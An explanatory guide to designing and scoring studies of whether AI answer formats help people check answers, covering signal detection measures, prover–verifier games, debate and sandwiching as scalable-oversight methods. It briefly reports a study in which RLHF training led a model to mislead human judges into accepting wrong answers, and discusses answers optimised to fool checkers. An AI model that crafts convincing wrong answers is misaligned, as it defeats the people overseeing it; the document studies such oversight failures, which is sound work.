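# How to test whether an AI output format makes answers easier to check

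## What it means for an answer to be checkable, and how a study tests it

An AI system can present the same answer as a bare result, a worked solution, a set of quotations, a program or a diagram. Each of these is an output format, the form in which the person checking the answer sees it and any support for it. A format makes answers easier to check if it helps people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Researchers test this with experiments in which people make many small judgements like the following one.

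*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports work done at OpenAI, includes a sample task. A person clicks "Start" and has 45 seconds to judge whether an AI's step-by-step solution to a school maths problem is correct. In the problem, a pink frog weighs 50 pounds, as much as a blue beetle or a green toad, 10 pounds less than a yellow snake and 20 pounds more than a red bird. The task is to find the total weight of a 20-pound container with one of each animal inside, and the AI's solution arrives at 260. The person clicks True or False without using scratch paper or a calculator, and should give a best guess if time runs out.

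The solution is correct, since 50 + 50 + 50 + 60 + 30 + 20 = 260. A hurried reader could still doubt it, because the frog "is a green toad" in one line and the final addition is done in a series of partial sums.

The judge is the person who presses the button, and the format here is a worked solution in sentences. The ground truth is whether the answer is correct, established independently; in this case a program compares the solution's final number with the known one. Kirchner and colleagues also print an incorrect solution. In the problem, two flatmates paint 1,150 square feet, a gallon covers 400 and costs $50, and they split the bill. The solution gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25, rounds up to four gallons and works out each share as $100. The true quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. The rest of the solution reads smoothly, and a judge without a calculator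 may well miss the error.

Crossing the ground truth with the judge's verdict gives four possible outcomes.

| | Judge says "correct" | Judge says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Right answer accepted | False rejection |
| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance | Wrong answer rejected |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accept, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that they reject. If six of ten judges press True on the wrong paint solution, the false acceptance rate on that item is 60%. A judge who always presses True never rejects a right answer but accepts every wrong one, so neither rate means much alone. Two measures calculated from both rates are sensitivity (d′), which measures how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, and criterion (c), which measures their tendency to accept or reject answers.

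The frog trial also has a small problem that a designer could miss. The instructions ask whether the whole solution is valid, but the ground truth covers only the final number. If the paint solution had miscalculated the quotient as 2.95, rounding up would still have given the right answer of three gallons. A judge who noticed the error and pressed False would then have been marked wrong.

### Completeness and soundness

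The standard for an ideal format comes from computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks in these two roles and adopted two requirements from the theory. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it to answer "yes" when that is correct, and sound if no prover can trick it into answering "yes" when the correct answer is "no".

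In one task, the verifier has to decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends the coordinates of a spot in the image. If there is a plus, the verifier finds it there and accepts. If there is none, the prover sends the coordinates of the most plus-like patch, and the verifier still rejects it.

Completeness requires only one helpful prover, while soundness must hold against every prover, including those that try to deceive. So in a study with people, a low false acceptance rate on a model's honest mistakes doesn't show how judges would respond to wrong answers designed to fool them.

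There is some disagreement about how to define completeness once the prover also has to find the answer. Kirchner and colleagues require the helpful prover to be correct on every problem and the verifier to accept what it produces. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object that this mixes up two things, since a model can fail on some problems and still give checkable proofs on others. Write π(x) for the prover's solution to problem x, and v(x, z) for the verifier's score for a solution z, where 1 means acceptance and 0 rejection. Their conditions are then:

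- Completeness: for every x, if π(x) is correct, then v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every x and every z, if z is incorrect, then v(x, z) = 0.

Their definition suits the study of formats better, because a fair comparison holds the answers fixed and changes only the presentation. Kim and Lee's system does something close to that. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form meant to be easier to check. The translator's accuracy was nearly the same as the solver's (56.9% against 57.0%), whereas a single model trained to be both correct and checkable reached 22.3%. They did not use human judges, so whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check is still unknown.

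People never meet either requirement perfectly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) therefore replaces them with error targets. The judge should accept a false claim with probability at most δ, and a true claim from an honest model with probability at least 1 − γ. Reducing one kind of error can increase the other. Suppose an organiser checks the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by testing randomly chosen requirements, and rejects the claim at the first failure. If one requirement in ten is violated, five random checks done without error will miss every violation with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. More checks would lower that probability. But if the schedule has no conflicts and the organiser mistakenly finds a violation in one check in twenty, five checks will reject the true claim about 23% of the time, and each further check will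 raise that rate.

### A property of a format and a judge together

Checkability is how well a given kind of judge can tell right answers from wrong ones in a given format. Other papers use "legibility" or "verifiability" for much the same thing. The definition includes the judge because the same material can help one judge but not another.

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates and three language models to judge answers to 40 competition-style maths problems. The judges saw either the question and answer alone (the answer-only condition) or the answering model's justification as well. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each student judged eight items per condition, so the difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is no real evidence of harm and no sign of a benefit. When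 the model judges had to answer at once, their accuracy rose from 55.0% without the justification to 84.8% with it.

Part of that jump is an artefact of how the researchers chose the 40 items. They made half of them items where instant model verdicts on the bare answer had been wrong, which puts the starting accuracy near 50%. More importantly, the same model judges reached 85.0% on bare answers once they had a short scratchpad to reason in, which suggests that a judge who can work the problem out has little to gain from a justification.

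Whether a format makes an answer checkable also depends on the task. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, compare two uses of highlighted text. A highlighted sentence in a trusted source is enough to confirm where Albert Einstein was born, but highlighted phrases in a film review are not enough to show whether the review is positive, since the rest of the text may outweigh them. Fok and Weld also point out that some formats can show that an answer is right but not that it is wrong. If an AI says a maze has an exit and draws a valid path, anyone can confirm the answer by following the line. If the path runs through a wall, the person checking knows that the argument is bad, but the maze may still have an exit.

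### Preference, readability and faithfulness

Three other properties of an answer are easy to mistake for checkability, and all of them are cheaper to measure.

Preference is whether people like an answer or choose it over another. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to score highly on a system built from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. On questions about long stories, human judges rated 9.4 percentage points more of its answers correct after training, although its accuracy barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted as correct rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

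The training behind that result had serious faults. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut the stories so short that in roughly 86–88% of examples the model could not have determined the answer. The scoring system never saw the story. In the one setting they re-ran, with full stories and a newer base model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the part of the study that used human judges. The original study is therefore poor evidence about what ordinary training does to models, but its human judgements are still a measured case of approval failing to match correctness. Ratings of helpfulness have the same weakness. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) notes that favourable ratings cannot establish whether people recognised a wrong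 result.

Readability is how easily a person can take in a text. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications in three cleaner styles (numbered steps, formal prose and simplified language) without changing the answers. On school-level maths problems, all three styles made model judges slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, for each of the three models whose answers were restyled. On harder maths, the effects were small and mixed. Human readers may differ from model judges.

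A format can make checking faster while making people worse at catching errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check details that an AI had extracted from science news articles, with about 30% of the details wrong. Participants saw the full article, three retrieved passages, or an explanation by a language model. Both short formats made checking faster, and confidence stayed high. People judged the details about as well with the passages as with the full article. With the explanations, they accepted more answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones. Measuring only speed and confidence would have made the explanations look successful.

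Faithfulness is whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. It matters a good deal to someone debugging a model, but much less to someone judging a single answer. Fok and Weld argue that an after-the-fact justification is good enough if it lets the judge check the answer, while the full list of weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful but useless for checking. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "verifiability without transparency" for answers that can be checked without a faithful explanation. A faithful record of bad reasoning can also mislead the judge, who may find it persuasive, or may spot a flaw and reject an answer that happens to be right.

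### Two bodies of research

The evidence on formats comes from two research traditions that developed mostly separately. One is scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker judge can supervise a stronger AI system. Its methods include debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge, and prover–verifier games. Much of this work aims to produce judgements reliable enough to train models on, so researchers worry about wrong answers that a model has learned to make convincing.

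Models now outperform most people on many tasks, so people must often judge arguments they could not have produced themselves. Even experts judge less well when there is too much to read, and *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) observes that nobody can read every AI-produced research artefact in a reasonable time.

Researchers who study human–AI decisions examine when people rely on AI advice and whether they rely on it in the right cases. They have repeatedly found that explanations make people agree with the AI more, whether or not it is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), for instance, explanations increased reliance mostly on trials where the AI's prediction was wrong, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

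Fok and Weld tried to explain such results with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Three of the other 24 showed a similar gain, but in those three, people did just as well with only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. However, Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations counted as allowing verification, after the results had been published. A test that deliberately varies the format would be stronger evidence. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), for example, compares plain step-by-step reasoning with three interactive versions and scores people on how accurately and quickly they verify the reasoning.

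The term over-reliance also comes from this tradition and means accepting a wrong AI answer that the person could have caught. The last condition matters because accepting a wrong answer can be reasonable. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, it is sensible to defer to the AI, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong, though the trial still counts as a false acceptance.

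### The decisions a study has to make

Behind the 45 seconds with the frog lie a number of choices, and a different choice at any of them could change which format comes out ahead. In the order in which a designer meets them, they are:

1. Which measures to report, given that judges can err by accepting or by rejecting.
2. Whether the AI should know something that the judge does not. The frog problem contains everything the judge needs, but in many reading tasks only the AI sees the passage.
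3. Whether the judges should be experts or novices in the subject.
4. How to recruit, train and pay them.
5. How much time to allow.
6. Where the wrong answers come from: a model's own errors, errors that the researchers plant, or errors that a model has optimised to win acceptance.
7. How to keep length and information equal, so that a comparison of a diagram with a paragraph does not turn into a comparison of more content with less.
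8. How to find out whether a format sharpens judgement or only makes people agree more often.

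## Measuring wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected

The simplest way to score judges is accuracy, the share of answers that they classify correctly. Accuracy combines two separate successes, accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and the mix depends on how many wrong answers the researchers put into the study. Write H for the share of right answers that judges accept and F for the share of wrong answers that they accept. F is then the false acceptance rate, and 1 − H is the false rejection rate. If e is the error share, the proportion of answers that are wrong, then:

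accuracy = (1 − e) × H + e × (1 − F)

With 5% of the answers wrong, a judge who accepts everything without reading it is 95% accurate.

Some studies report how often people accept the AI's answers:

acceptance = (1 − e) × H + e × F

A judge can have the ideal acceptance rate without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If 70% of the answers are right, a judge who accepts a random 70% of them has the ideal rate but judges only 58% of the answers correctly on average.

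*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice, whether or not the person could have caught the error, and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These are the two errors this section measures. A study of formats should report the rate of each error and the number of judgements each rate is based on.

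### Recovering the two rates from a published study

Irons and colleagues compared full articles, retrieved passages and AI explanations, and published enough data to calculate both rates. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that supplies paid study participants, and assigned 54 to each format. The retrieved passages were the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. Each person judged 15 answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The model's own answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones, so that 30% of the answers were wrong on average.

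Acceptance differed a lot between the groups, although accuracy did not differ significantly (p = .08) and average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group.

The two published averages are enough to find F, because right answers contribute equally to both and cancel out when one is subtracted from the other:

F = ½ × [1 + (acceptance − accuracy) / e]

For the explanation group, that gives ½ × [1 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.3], or 59.5%. H then follows from the acceptance formula.

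| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (published) | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance (published) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| False acceptance rate, F (calculated) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| False rejection rate, 1 − H (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

People with explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers, over twice the rate of people with the full article. The explanation group's overall accuracy still looks respectable because they rejected hardly any right answers.

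These rates are calculated from group means, so they need checking. Irons and colleagues plotted each group's accuracy on the wrong answers alone and tested the differences. The explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the article group and 1.78 below the passage group. The calculated gaps are 33 and 40 percentage points, which would imply standard deviations of about 28 and 23 points among judges within a group. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of a little over 20 points when each judge sees only four or five wrong answers, so the calculated rates are consistent with the reported differences.

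The 30% is also an average, and the researchers dropped some responses, mainly where people had not opened the support. The share of wrong answers among the remaining responses may therefore differ. If it were a third, the false acceptance rates would be 29%, 22% and 59%, which would not change the conclusion.

### Changing the error share reverses the ranking

Now keep H and F as they are and change only how many answers are wrong.

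| Share of answers that are wrong | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 84% | 95% | 95% |
| 30% (as in the study) | 86% | 83% | 81% | 70% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% | 69% | 50% |

The explanation is the worst format when half the answers are wrong and the best when 5% are. It overtakes the full article once the error share falls below about 18%. Two teams could run the same interface with equally capable judges and publish opposite conclusions, simply because one of them included more errors. (The calculation assumes that judges behave the same way when errors become rare, which is doubtful.)

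People with explanations reach 95% accuracy, which is barely higher than if they accepted every answer. Among 1,000 answers with 50 wrong, they would accept 30 wrong answers and reject 18 right ones. That makes 48 errors, compared with 50 from accepting everything. People with the full article would accept 13 wrong answers and reject 87 right ones, so the explanations' advantage comes entirely from fewer false rejections.

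Balanced accuracy removes the dependence on the error share. It is the average of H and 1 − F, which equals the accuracy judges would have if half the answers were wrong:

balanced accuracy = ½ × [H + (1 − F)]

Balanced accuracy is 82%, 82% and 69% for the three formats. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges, whether human or model, and show how other measures can mislead. In one example, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a safety rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the acceptable responses, while judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. B scores higher on plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

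Youden's J is the difference H − F, where H is the share of right answers that judges accept and F is the share of wrong answers they accept. Suppose someone uses judges' acceptance rates to compare two AI models, and one model gives 10 percentage points more right answers than the other. The acceptance rates will then differ by J × 10 points. J is 0.65 for the full article and 0.39 for the explanation, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as about 6.5 points with the article and 4 with the explanation. Researchers who train models on human verdicts would therefore get a weaker signal from the explanation.

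Balanced accuracy weights the two kinds of error equally, which applications seldom need. It can also be the same for judges with opposite tendencies. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models deciding whether a question calls for an outside tool such as a search. Their balanced accuracies were 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most questions, including many that did not need it. Telling the first model to use the tool more often should help it but would harm the second.

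### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones and how readily the judge accepts answers. It assumes that each answer gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is right. Right answers give more evidence on average than wrong ones, but the two distributions overlap. The judge picks a threshold and accepts every answer whose evidence is above it.

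Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give a practical guide to the arithmetic, which in the simplest case is:

- d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

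The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge who guesses has H equal to F and a d′ of 0. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting answers.

For the explanation group, z(0.981) is 2.07 and z(0.595) is 0.24, which gives a d′ of 1.83 and a c of −1.15. The full-article group has a d′ of 1.97 and a c of −0.35, and the passage group has a d′ of 1.87 and a c of −0.07. All six d′ and c values come from group means. On this analysis, people told right answers from wrong ones almost equally well with all three formats, and the explanation group's 60% false acceptance rate comes mostly from a readiness to accept answers.

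The explanation group was 13 points behind on balanced accuracy but not behind on d′, because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold judges used, while d′ estimates how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones at any threshold. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, the explanation group's balanced accuracy would have been 82%, the same as the others.

That conclusion depends heavily on a few judgements. The explanation group judged roughly 570 right answers and rejected about 11 of them. A dozen more rejections would have lowered H from 98% to 96% and d′ from 1.8 to 1.5. When a rate is close to 0 or 1, a small difference in the count makes a large difference in z, because the normal curve is very thin at its ends.

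### Rates of exactly 0 or 1

If a judge accepts every right answer, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. This happens often when each judge sees only a few items. A judge who sees five wrong answers can have a false acceptance rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, and d′ is impossible to calculate at 0% or 100%.

The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) used to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. It adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials:

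- H* = (right answers accepted + 0.5) / (right answers shown + 1)
- F* = (wrong answers accepted + 0.5) / (wrong answers shown + 1)

An older rule replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. This rule is more biased than the log-linear correction and can either overestimate or underestimate d′, whereas the log-linear correction consistently underestimates it. Researchers should apply the log-linear correction to every judge, including those without rates of 0 or 1, so that judges with nearly identical records are treated the same way.

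The correction can distort d′ when right and wrong answers are unequal in number. If a judge sees ten right and five wrong answers and accepts all fifteen, they haven't distinguished right from wrong, so d′ should be 0. But H* is 10.5/11 and F* is 5.5/6, which gives a d′ of 0.31. A format that makes many people accept everything would therefore seem to give them some sensitivity. Adding amounts in proportion to the number of right and wrong answers solves this. Here, that means adding two thirds to the number of right answers accepted and one third to the number of wrong answers accepted, with twice those amounts added to the corresponding trial counts.

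Pooling all judges before calculating the rates avoids most zeros, but it underestimates d′ when judges have different thresholds. For example, suppose two judges both have a d′ of 2, but one is cautious (c = 1) and the other is trusting (c = −1). The cautious judge accepts 50% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, and the trusting judge accepts 98% and 50%. Their averaged rates are 74% and 26%, which give a d′ of only 1.28. The values calculated above for Irons and colleagues could be too low for the same reason, and by different amounts for different formats.

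A regression deals with both difficulties. Code a right answer as x = +½ and a wrong one as x = −½, and fit:

probability of accepting = Φ(−c + d′ × x)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the inverse of z. The coefficient on x is d′, and the intercept is −c. Adding a term for the format estimates its effect on the criterion, c, and adding a term for the product of format and x estimates its effect on d′. The researcher can also let c and d′ vary between judges and let difficulty vary between answers.

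*Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* applied both the direct formulas and the regression to doctors' decisions about whether to make an urgent referral in 48 written cases, 24 of which warranted one. The direct formulas required adding 0.5 to every cell. The regression needed no correction and accounted for the repeated decisions by each doctor.

### Confidence ratings and the equal-variance assumption

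The formulas for d′ and c assume that evidence varies equally for right and wrong answers. But wrong answers could easily vary more, since some are absurd and others are wrong in a single detail. You can't detect this from a single pair of H and F, because any pair fits the equal-variance model exactly.

Confidence ratings supply the missing information. Suppose judges rate 100 right and 100 wrong answers on a four-step scale that combines the verdict with how sure they are:

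| Judge's rating | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Surely right | 50 | 10 |
| Probably right | 30 | 20 |
| Probably wrong | 15 | 30 |
| Surely wrong | 5 | 40 |

A strict judge who accepted only the "surely right" answers would have H = 0.50 and F = 0.10. Accepting the "probably right" ones too raises H to 0.80 and F to 0.30, and accepting everything except "surely wrong" raises them to 0.95 and 0.60. Plotting H against F for every threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is 0.81 here, which means that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 81% of the time, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

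The AUC doesn't assume normal distributions or depend on where judges draw the line between accepting and rejecting, but it does depend on people using the scale consistently. An equal-variance d′ can be calculated from it as √2 × z(AUC). *Represented but misread* (2026) used this method on language models judging whether texts were AI-written, and measured c separately at the models' natural yes-or-no threshold. It also tested the theory by telling the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, which should change the criterion but not d′. Researchers could run the same check on human judges by varying the stated error rate.

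To test the equal-variance assumption, plot z(H) against z(F) at each threshold. If the evidence is normally distributed, the points fall on a straight line, and its slope m is the standard deviation for wrong answers divided by that for right answers. In the example above, the slope is close to 1, and d′ is 1.28, 1.37 and 1.39 at the three thresholds, so the simple formula does little harm. When the slope is clearly different from 1, a generalised measure takes its place:

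dₐ = √(2 / (1 + m²)) × [z(H) − m × z(F)]

The choice can decide a comparison. Here is the sensitivity of the three formats in the Irons experiment under different slopes, again calculated from the group means:

| Slope m | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (right answers vary more) | 2.06 | 1.86 | 2.20 |
| 1 (equal variance) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| 1.43 (wrong answers vary more) | 1.81 | 1.81 | 1.40 |

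The explanation format ranks as the best, a close third or clearly the worst depending on the slope, which can't be determined from the published averages. The slope matters this much because the explanation group's threshold is so far from the others'. When two groups have similar thresholds, the slope hardly affects which one ranks higher.

Irons and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 after every verdict. Combining the rating with the verdict gives a ten-step scale, which is enough to estimate a slope for each format, but they report only average confidence. Other researchers can estimate the slopes if a study publishes its ratings separately for right and wrong answers.

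Without ratings, a researcher can trace part of the curve by shifting the criterion, for instance by paying some judges more for catching errors and others more for accepting right answers. Otherwise, it is safest to report H and F and make no claim about sensitivity.

### What a criterion shift means for a designer

A drop in d′ means that the format gives judges less useful information or obscures the information it gives, so the designer has to change the content. Instructions, feedback or information about how often the AI is wrong may correct a shift in c without a change to the format. In the Irons experiment, people in the explanation group read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The prompt actually told the model to justify the answer it was given, although the model sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. The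 description people read may account for some of their bias towards accepting answers, and a more accurate one might reduce it.

Whether a shift does harm depends on where the threshold ought to be. Under the equal-variance model, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

best c = ln[(e × cost of a false acceptance) / ((1 − e) × cost of a false rejection)] / d′

When 30% of answers are wrong and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best c is about −0.45 for all three formats. The full-article group came close, at −0.35. The explanation group's −1.15 would have been best if only 11% of the answers had been wrong, and the passage group's −0.07 would have been best if 47% had been wrong.

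*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly divides people's losses into those from relying on the AI too much or too little overall and those from failing to tell the good cases from the bad. With the best threshold, the explanation group would have been about 84% accurate instead of 81%. It trailed the full-article group by 4.9 points, so about 3.5 of those points come from the threshold and the rest from lower sensitivity, if the equal-variance model holds.

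The relative harm of the two errors can matter more than any of this. With 30% of answers wrong, the explanation beats the full article only if a false rejection is at least about twice as harmful as a false acceptance. With 5% wrong, the explanation is better until a false acceptance is about four times as harmful as a false rejection. Someone checking a drug dose and someone checking film recommendations could therefore reasonably prefer different formats given the same data.

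The criterion therefore matters as much as d′ when nobody will be able to correct it. Members of the public who use a product without training will have whatever criterion the format leads them to adopt. A company that trains its reviewers and tracks their errors can adjust the criterion later, so d′ is the better guide there.

Leaning towards rejection can also make checkers less accurate. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check recommendations, such as the best French restaurant in Nashville that met certain requirements. They kept the recommendation and the customer reviews fixed and varied only the account of the steps the AI had supposedly taken. As the accounts grew more detailed, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. False acceptances fell from 1.4% to zero, but false rejections rose from 39% to 60%.

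Chen and colleagues treat a flawed recommendation as the signal and rejecting it as the hit, so the change in c from −0.94 to −1.59 in their tables means people became stricter about accepting recommendations, not more lenient. If accepting a right answer is the hit, as in the formulas above, c goes from +0.94 to +1.59. Anyone comparing criteria across papers has to check first which response each paper counts as a hit. d′ has the same sign either way.

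They conclude that the judges became more suspicious but could still tell sound recommendations from flawed ones as well as before. The false rejections support the first claim, but the evidence for the second is weak. The judges caught all of the roughly 285 flawed recommendations shown with the detailed accounts, so the d′ of 2.66 depends largely on the correction for extreme rates. A harder set of errors might have revealed a change in ability.

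If the two errors are weighted equally, the detailed account raises the total penalty for 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, from 202 units to 300. It lowers the total only if a missed error counts about fifteen times as much as a false rejection. Some of the false rejections occurred because the judges could not tell which restaurant an unlabeled review described. Adding the restaurant's name to the display reduced false rejections by up to 32 points and corrected much of the shift in the judges' criterion.

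People deciding whether to take AI advice can also be too reluctant. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using signal detection to study how people notice inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions about topics such as skin cancer and faked videos. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which means people were weak at telling right AI answers from wrong ones and strongly inclined to keep their own.

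In one of the datasets, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues conclude that following the advice more often would have helped them considerably, even if they got no better at telling right advice from wrong. More acceptance does harm where the person is more accurate than the AI. Four of the datasets included explanations of the AI's advice, but these produced no clear overall pattern in d′ or c.

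Scoring right and wrong answers separately can also show whether accuracy improved only because people became more suspicious. Earlier training in spotting AI-generated faces raised people's detection of generated images by nearly 20 points but made them 5 points worse on real ones. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute session on the visible flaws in AI-generated images. The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 points from 72%, driven by a 14-point gain on real photographs, where added suspicion would have lowered it.

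## Giving the AI knowledge that the judge lacks

A format can only help judges with answers that they could not have assessed without it. In the maths study by Zhu and colleagues, students did so well when shown answers without justifications that even a perfect justification could have added only about 16 points. To measure how much a format helps, researchers need questions on which the AI knows more than the judge.

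A simple model shows what easy questions cost. Suppose judges know the answer to a share k of the questions, and a format lets them get a share a of the others right. Then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

Suppose that, on questions whose answers they don't already know, judges are right 70% of the time with one format and 90% with another. If they know none of the answers in advance, about 60 judgements per format give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they already know 80% of the answers, their overall scores are 94% and 98%, and the same chance of detecting the difference requires about 370 judgements per format.

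The knowledge gap creates a problem, because someone still has to know the ground truth. Researchers have worked around this in several ways, which imitate different situations.

### Ways to make the gap

In most experiments on debate, the people or models doing the arguing can read a text that the judge can't. The judge sees only the question and whatever the debaters quote or claim. The text usually comes from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) used QuALITY's science-fiction stories, with questions that most readers got wrong when they had 45 seconds to look at the story and that every reader without a time limit got right. The judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge helps little with an invented story, and in 91% of the debates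 the judges' opening estimates were within five points of 50–50.

Hiding a passage from the judge simulates a case where the AI has read something the judge has no time to read, such as a long legal file. The setup is artificial because the judge lacks only the text, and handing it over would close the gap. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that future systems will probably also exceed people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, which nobody can hand over.

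Hidden-passage studies also depend on verified quotes. Software checks each quote against the story and marks exact matches, so the judge knows they are genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that without this check, whoever defends the wrong answer could make up a story in which it is right. In their tests with a model judge, accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with both arguments and quotes, and highest with quotes alone. Of the 16 human judges who replied to a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotes. Much of a format's success in such a study may therefore come from the verification. If the real product cannot verify its quotes, the study should include a version without verification.

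A second kind of knowledge gap comes from asking laypeople about law, medicine or science. Like a patient with a diagnosis or a client with a contract, they lack the background as well as the facts. But they know some of the answers, and outside a study they could look up others.

Researchers can also give the AI and the judge the same material and rely on the AI being more capable. This setup is closest to the problem that scalable oversight is meant to solve, but it also seems to be the hardest one in which to show a benefit. When Kenton and colleagues gave weaker model judges the same information as the debaters, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judges answer directly.

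Sandwiching can use any of these gaps. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an early test. The model's ability lies between that of ordinary participants and that of experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then score the result. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, and clinicians then assess it. The experts provide a check that nobody could provide if the AI surpassed everyone, so the design can test a method only up to expert level. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by scoring participants against an existing answer key and letting them talk to the model but not retrain it.

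### Unaided accuracy and accuracy with full information

Every study needs two reference points. Unaided accuracy is how often judges are right with no help from the AI, and full-information accuracy is how often they are right with everything the AI has. A format can only make a difference between the two. Khan and colleagues express its success as the share of the gap that it recovers:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the format − unaided accuracy) / (full-information accuracy − unaided accuracy)

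The paper's human judges were right 60% of the time unaided and 88% of the time after reading debates. The paper used 89% as the full-information figure, so debate closed 28 points of the 29-point gap, or 97%, which looks almost perfect.

Both reference points are less reliable than the formula suggests. The 60% came from a later experiment with 24 different questions. People who cannot see the story should score about 50%, so the wording of some right answers may have given them away. The 89% came from other readers, who answered a broader set of hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all unhurried readers had answered correctly, and they treat 89% as a minimum. When they combined the verdicts of up to six judges per question, giving more weight to more confident verdicts, accuracy after debates rose as high as 98%. If 98% is the upper reference point, debate recovered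 74% of the gap.

The upper reference point also affects how to interpret a null result. Khan and colleagues let some judges question the debaters between rounds and found no gain over judges who only read the transcript. If the highest achievable score is 89%, judges at 88% had almost no room to improve, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit. If the limit is nearer 98%, the result is evidence that the questions didn't help.

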